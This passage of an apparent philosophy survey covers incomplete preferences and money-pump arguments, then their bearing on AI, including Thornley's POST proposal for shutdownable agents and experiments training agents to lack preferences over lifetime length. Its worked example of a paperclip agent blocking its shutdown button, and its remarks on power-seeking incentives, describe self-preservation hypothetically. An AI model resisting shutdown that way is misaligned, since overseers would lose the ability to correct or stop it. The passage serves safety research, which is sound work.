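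Gustafsson's result is compatible with the proof about Nora, because her sharpenings are all transitive and those of the person in the lottery case are all intransitive. If preferences are complete on every sharpening, a person who does not prefer one option must weakly prefer the other. It follows that one of Nora's steps was wrong and that the preferences in the lottery case are cyclic. Neither conclusion follows if preferences are incomplete, because a person can then lack a preference for one option without weakly preferring the other.

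This is a problem for anyone who uses the Small Improvement Argument to show that rational preferences can be incomplete. That argument rules out indifference only by assuming that preferences are transitive. But if Gustafsson is right, we cannot use the money pump to defend transitivity unless we have already ruled out incompleteness, so a defender of incompleteness needs some other reason to accept transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, makes the related point that we can run the argument in reverse, assuming completeness and concluding that transitivity fails.

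### What small changes can show

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity such arguments require. They consider small improvements, small worsenings, and small changes that leave the person indifferent. In an example of the last kind, a music lover is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts and has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but prefers the second concert to the opera. Each kind of change requires a different part of transitivity. For a small improvement, the necessary and sufficient condition is that if she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, she prefers A+ to B.

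If she violates this condition, her preferences can still be complete. She could prefer A+ to A and be indifferent between B and each of them. Her strict preferences would not form a cycle, and from all three options she could choose one, such as A+, that she liked at least as much as the others. But someone could exploit her. She might trade A+ for B and then B for A, since she is indifferent each time, and then pay to get A+ back.

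If her preferences are incomplete instead, they can satisfy a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. This requires that if she likes x at least as much as y, y at least as much as z, and so on down a chain, she never prefers the last option to the first. Van Hees and colleagues say that this rules out money pumps. They draw the surprising conclusion that small changes may reveal a problem for rational choice only if preferences are complete.

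That conclusion seems too strong. Nora's preferences are Suzumura-consistent, since her only ranking among the three options is A above A−. She can still go from A to B to A−, because she has a gap at both steps. Suzumura consistency rules out pumps in which the agent weakly prefers each new option to the one she gives up. It does not rule out the two-offer pump or answer Gustafsson's argument that precaution would make her pay in the four-offer pump.

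### Is apparent incommensurability really vagueness?

If the two readings have different consequences, we need to know which is right. Broome used to argue for vagueness from what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if Y is determinately not better than X, but it is not ruled out that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* illustrates the argument with a philosophy job and a range of banking jobs that differ only in salary. Suppose the philosophy job is incommensurable with the banking job at any salary from 100 to 150, and at 151 it is unsettled whether the banking job is better or still incommensurable. The philosophy job is not better than the banking job at 150, so it cannot be better than the one at 151. But it is not ruled out that the banking job at 151 is better. By the collapsing principle, it is better,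 which contradicts the assumption that this is unsettled. So if any of the jobs were incommensurable, the range of salaries at which they are incommensurable would need sharp boundaries. This is hard to believe, and Broome concluded that there are no incommensurable jobs.

But the principle has counterexamples. In one by Erik Carlson, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly counts, but Alf is better at rhetoric, and it is indeterminate whether rhetoric counts. Beth is determinately not better than Alf, but it doesn't follow that Alf is better than Beth, since they may be equally good. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* offers another counterexample, which persuaded Broome that the principle is not always true. Broome still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases, but he now relies more on the example of Sartre's student.

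Rabinowicz points out that Carlson's cases concern the border between better and equally good, whereas Broome's argument concerns the border between better and incommensurable. He offers a case of the second kind from population ethics. Some people think that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if her life falls within a certain range of wellbeing. If the top of the range is vague, there are lives for which it is unsettled whether adding them makes the world better or leaves it incommensurable with the original. But it is determinate that adding them does not make the world worse.

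Rabinowicz also has a model in which both vagueness and incommensurability occur. One option is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it. If people may have either of the two orderings given for Nora, then A and B are determinately incommensurable. Vagueness arises only when it is unsettled which orderings are permissible. Rabinowicz therefore treats these orderings as preferences that different people may have, rather than as sharpenings. The model shows that the two are compatible. It gives less reason to think that incommensurability exists, since someone who doubts this need not accept the neutral range or agree that both orderings are determinately permissible.

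Elson's own argument for vagueness doesn't use the collapsing principle. He says we already know that many words are vague, so those who believe in a further phenomenon should explain why we need it. In his example, Katie is choosing between a cheap beach holiday in Florida and an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba. Suppose Florida scores 30 for price and 10 for adventure, and Churchill scores 10 and 21. If a point for price is worth half a point for adventure, Churchill wins by 26 to 25. If it is worth 0.6, Florida wins by 28 to 27. If it is unsettled which of these weights is right, it is unsettled which holiday is better. Making Churchill five kronor more expensive would not change this, so vagueness can explain the insensitivity to small changes that people take as a sign of incommensurability.

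This seems to explain many hard choices well, but it doesn't show that vagueness explains all of them. Elson also says that he has no convincing theory of how a series of permissible choices can lead to a loss, and that vagueness has no decisive advantage on this point. Broome disagrees, since he thinks the vagueness account is strongest on series of choices.

### Chang's two objections

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, which appeared with Broome's chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, Chang rejects the vague reading for two reasons. The first is that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, but not a hard one. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if we stipulate that banking is a better career than interior design, how the two compare is still an open question. Chang thinks this openness is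 a fact about the careers and not just a lingering feeling of doubt. Dougherty draws a similar contrast between the reddish-orange patch and the embryo.

Elson replies with two versions of a college admissions job. In one, the staff must admit the best candidate. In the other, they must admit the candidate with the higher test scores unless that candidate has done "substantially" fewer hours of volunteering. The first version involves a hard choice and the second a vague rule, but in both the staff have to pick arbitrarily if two candidates are too close to call. This shows that arbitrary choice can be acceptable in a hard case. It doesn't fully answer Chang, who can agree that the staff may pick someone and still deny that picking settles who was better.

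In her second objection, Chang accepts Broome's proof but draws the opposite conclusion. If hard choices were vague, someone who went from banking to design and then back to banking without a bonus would have made a mistake. Chang thinks this need not be a mistake. If one option were always at least as good as the other, our reasons would determine everything we did. In hard choices, we can decide for ourselves what to pursue, and change direction later even if we lose something by it. On this view, the options are on a par, and a person can create a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it.

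This is persuasive about someone who spends five years in an orchestra and then returns to law at a lower salary. She may have learned something about herself, or come to care about different things. It is less persuasive about Nora, who knew of both offers before she accepted either, and could have had the same law post with another $100. Broome can also allow for much of what Chang wants, since he doesn't think Nora's first choice obliges her to refuse the second offer. They disagree about whether she must have made a mistake somewhere. Chang's argument that people should be free to change direction does not seem to settle that, because we can be free to do something that is a mistake.

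## Can an AI agent with incomplete preferences avoid dominated sequences?

Money pumps interest writers on AI because Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others predicted that advanced AI systems would act as expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. They reasoned that anyone could exploit an agent that chose differently, and that a capable agent would not stay exploitable. An agent with a preferential gap cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. If it has a gap between B and both A and A+, B would need the same utility as A and the same utility as A+, but A+ must have a higher utility than A.

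The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem supports the prediction. According to the best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. The theorem therefore assumes completeness. Money pumps might provide an argument for completeness, though not a theorem. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

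Thornley also distinguishes Gustafsson's conclusion that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that advanced agents will have them, which the prediction about AI depends on. An agent might violate a principle of rationality without losing anything, and then it would have no incentive to change. So we need to know whether an agent can keep its incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated sequences.

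### Three rules for trading

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine an agent made up of two people, David and John, who order pizza together. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. The pair prefers one topping to another only if both of them do. It therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of the others.

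Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom. This is the single-souring pump that Nora faced. In the single-sweetening pump, the agent starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The agent knows about both offers from the start. In either series, ending with mushroom is a dominated result, because the agent could have had pepperoni.

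A myopic agent considers each trade separately and may accept or refuse when it has no preference. It can end up with mushroom in both series.

In 2019 John Wentworth suggested a more cautious rule, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This agent keeps its pepperoni in the souring pump. But in the sweetening pump it refuses the anchovy, because it doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom, so it never gets the chance to take the pepperoni.

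Under Thornley's rule, an agent never takes an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, the agent may swap pepperoni for anchovy, but must then refuse the mushroom. This rule isn't enough in the sweetening pump, because an agent that keeps its mushroom hasn't yet turned down any pepperoni. Thornley therefore extended the rule to whole series of trades. The agent rules out any series if another available series leads to something it prefers, and chooses freely among the rest. In the sweetening pump, it must then accept the anchovy, which it may keep or trade for pepperoni.

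| Rule | Possible results, starting with pepperoni | Possible results, starting with mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni |
| Wentworth's | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Thornley's, extended | Pepperoni, anchovy | Anchovy, pepperoni |

Thornley's rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has a choice between B and C. Suppose also that it prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. Turning down A could then lead only to B or C, both of which it likes less than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned A down.

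Thornley's rule also works for the four offers that led Nora to pay. The best results she can reach are law with $1,000 and the orchestra with no fee, so she refuses both law posts that come with less money. If she also turns down the free place in the orchestra, the rule forbids her to take the place with a fee, so she keeps the law post with $1,000. If she knows that she follows the rule, she doesn't need Gustafsson's precaution.

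### Petersen's theorem

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent discards any plan still open to it that it likes less than another, along with any that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It also may not follow a remaining plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

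Assume that the agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent and that it knows every offer in a finite series. Then it never ends up with something it likes less than another outcome it could have reached. The result also holds when chance affects what happens, under three further assumptions:

- The agent evaluates a plan by what it would do in each eventuality.
- Its preferences between plans stay the same as it goes along.
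- The probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

If the agent plans by backward induction, Petersen can drop the last assumption.

He also shows that backward induction doesn't give this guarantee if the agent ignores how its plans compared earlier. So the guarantee depends on the agent considering those earlier comparisons, which Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability forbids.

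Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that it hardly matters whether an artificial agent is irrational in Gustafsson's sense. An agent can clearly avoid the pump by making a plan and sticking to it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and treat the success of such rules as a reason to doubt separability. Sticking to the plan also requires less of this agent than of someone with cyclic preferences. Dougherty's Jones would have to refuse a trade she wanted, whereas the pizza agent only has to use its plan to break a tie.

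This seems right as an answer to the prediction. If the agent can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, the loss gives it no reason to change them. But even if an agent could follow the rule, training might not produce one that does.

### What if the agent doesn't know which offers are coming?

Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. An agent that holds mushroom may refuse anchovy because it doesn't know that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. Petersen replies that the mistake comes from the agent's ignorance of future trades rather than its incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy might also keep the mushroom and regret it.

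It is harder to say what the agent should do if it knows only the probabilities. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the pepperoni offer comes. If the agent takes the anchovy, it can get pepperoni on heads and will keep the anchovy on tails. It likes neither of these less than mushroom, and it likes pepperoni more. So keeping the mushroom may look like a mistake.

Thornley denies that it must be one, because a principle that required the agent to take the gamble would make its preferences cyclic. Four gambles on the same coin show this.

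| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| 2 | Stale anchovy | Pepperoni |
| 3 | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| 4 | Stale mushroom | Anchovy with extra cheese |

If staleness and extra cheese are too minor to close the gaps, gamble 1 gives something better than gamble 2 on heads and nothing worse on tails, so the principle ranks gamble 1 higher. In the same way, the principle ranks 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1. This cycle is a good reason to reject the principle, although an agent with gaps that rejects it may sometimes pass up a gamble that could only have helped.

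### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. In their example, David has utilities of 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, while John has 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. Either can veto a trade.

Suppose that in 30 of 90 orders, they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and in the other 60, they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could instead sign a contract beforehand under which John gives up his veto and a single coin toss decides whether David gives up his.

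| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total utility | John's total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 30 | 60 | 0 | 210 | 120 |
| Contract, on average | 0 | 60 | 30 | 240 | 150 |

They expect the same number of anchovy pizzas as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, and both of them like that change. Whichever way the coin lands, their choices now fit a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to more complete ones.

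Thornley answers that the gain comes from the veto rule. An agent that knew about all 90 trades and followed Thornley's own rule would compare whole plans, and would not settle for 30 mushroom pizzas when it could have had 30 pepperoni ones. If it did not know about the trades, it would not see that it was missing anything, so it would have no reason to sign a contract.

But a designer, evolution or a training process could complete the agent's preferences beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this to explain why their agent is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs the contract, a combination they admit is odd. Thornley accepts that a designer might do this, but replies that a designer could also choose to leave the preferences incomplete. He has also conceded that an agent may have no reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. If it came to prefer pepperoni to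 anchovy, it would make no choice that looked worse by its present preferences. For AI, this seems a more serious threat to incomplete preferences than money pumps are, because developers train their systems and may not notice which gaps the training removes.

### Could it end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

Wentworth has a related worry about Petersen's rule. Once the agent has picked a plan, it sticks to it, and from then on it may behave like an agent with complete preferences. The gaps in its preferences would then affect only its initial choice of plan.

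Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. An agent's incomplete preferences can also show in its later choices. Suppose the pizza agent swaps pepperoni for anchovy, swaps back, and then refuses to swap pepperoni for anchovy with extra cheese. Thornley's rule allows this. An agent with complete preferences would have to be indifferent between pepperoni and anchovy to make the first two trades, and would then have to accept the third.

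The sweetening pump is a harder case for this reply. The agent has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, yet it must accept the anchovy in the first trade because this gives it access to pepperoni, though it may still finish with either anchovy or pepperoni, as Petersen says. So an agent can have no preference between two options and still reliably choose one of them when that choice gives it access to something better.

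Petersen also considers offers that the agent had never thought of. Because the agent must avoid anything worse than what it has turned down, these offers can force its choice between two options with a preferential gap between them. He limits how far this can go by assuming that the options fall into classes, with a ranking inside each class and gaps between classes. Pepperoni and mushroom form one class, and anchovy forms another. If preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. People's preferences often don't fit this pattern. Nora, for example, presumably ranks both law and the orchestra above unemployment, so law and the orchestra could not be in separate classes.

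### Why build an agent with gaps?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons to want incomplete preferences in an AI system. One is faithfulness to the people it serves. If someone like Nora has not formed a preference between two careers, an assistant with complete preferences might steer her towards one anyway. The other is safety, since many utility functions give an agent that maximises them an incentive to gain power and avoid being shut down.

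Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe another problem, with learning from people. Developers often train language models by having a person choose between two answers. If she can't compare them, she still has to pick one, and she may pick differently next time. The system then models her as irrational, which can give it less reason to defer to her. For shutdown, however, they propose giving absolute priority to obeying the instruction, rather than leaving a gap in the system's preferences.

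Thornley's proposal does use gaps for shutdown. He made it in a 2023 entry to the AI Alignment Awards contest and again in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one, a slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer it. The agent may then resist shutdown if the long life improved, or try to get itself shut down if the short one did. Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's existence up to shutdown. Unlike Nora's gap, these gaps would survive improvements of any size. Grouping trajectories by length also gives the classes that Petersen's last result requires.

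Most real actions lead to many possible lengths with different probabilities. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, when two actions could lead to the same set of lengths, the agent works out each action's expected utility given each length, adds these up without weighting them by how likely each length is, and picks the action with the higher total.

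Suppose an agent wants paperclips and will make 10 in a short life or 100 in a long one. A short life and a long life are equally likely if it does nothing. By giving up one paperclip, it can block its shutdown button and raise the chance of a long life to 90%.

| Action | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips | Total under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 100 | 55 | 110 |
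| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 90 | 108 |

An expected-utility maximiser blocks the button, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone, even though its goal is a bad one.

Thornley remarks that such agents have complete preferences in deployment. If every action leaves some chance of every length of life, Neutrality+ can rank all the actions. An agent could therefore act on a complete ranking and still be safe to shut down, as long as the ranking gave no weight to the chance of shutdown. It would lose that safety if it completed its preferences by ranking long lives above short ones.

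Wentworth's worry about plans applies here too. An agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen agrees that a gap alone wouldn't prevent this, and relies on the other parts of Thornley's proposal to prevent it.

### Training agents to have gaps

Researchers have begun to test whether agents can be trained to satisfy POST. They count an agent as preferring X to Y if it always picks X, and as lacking a preference if it picks between them at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested simple agents that move around a single small grid, called a gridworld, collecting coins. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then used hundreds of grids and also fine-tuned a language model. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent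 can choose a shorter or a longer run.

The agent plays the same grid many times but cannot remember its earlier runs. In each run it chooses a length, and its basic reward is the share of the coins available at that length that it collects. With two lengths, the researchers multiply this reward by 0.9 raised to the power a − (i − 1)/2, where i is the number of the current run and a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if the agent chose that length in both earlier runs, 1 if it did so in one, and about 1.11 if it did so in neither. The agent does best by varying its choices, and without memory it can only do this by choosing at random.

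Cullen and colleagues trained two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects given the length it chose, and neutrality measures how randomly it chooses the length.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
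| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The PPO and A2C agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because their randomness reduced overfitting. The language model chose one of five actions in response to each written description of a grid.

Random choice alone would not distinguish a gap from indifference. But the coins on offer differ from grid to grid, and an indifferent agent would favour the longer run when it led to a more valuable coin. So these results are some evidence of real gaps. They don't show whether the agents would avoid a money pump, or whether a more capable agent would leave its shutdown button alone in settings other than a coin game.

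### Do language models already have incomplete preferences?

Many tests of language models' preferences use forced choices, which can hide gaps in those preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on something else. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. This suggests that forced choices make models look more decided than they are. But "equal" may mean indifference, and "depends" may only mean that the question left out something important. Finding a gap would require improving one option slightly and checking whether the answer changed.

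Two other studies don't test whether models' preferences are complete. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This fits the prediction that capable agents come to resemble utility maximisers, but the models had to choose, so the study couldn't detect gaps in their preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean that a model gives no probability to answers outside the menu, so a model could score perfectly even if it had gaps between all the options on the menu.

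Models can also be bad at recognising gaps in other people's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left some bundles of goods incomparable, so the correct answer for those bundles was "can't decide". In a follow-up, two models almost never gave that answer, although they got every matched question with a definite answer right. An assistant that reasons like this might report a preference that its user doesn't have.

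*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the closest case to the pizza agent. It attributes a model's inconsistent choices to several rankings, each coherent by itself. If a model acts on one ranking at a time, the souring pump could work on it. It would swap pepperoni for anchovy on David's ranking, then anchovy for mushroom on John's. To avoid this, the model would need something like Thornley's rule, and testing it on a sequence of trades could show whether it has such a rule.
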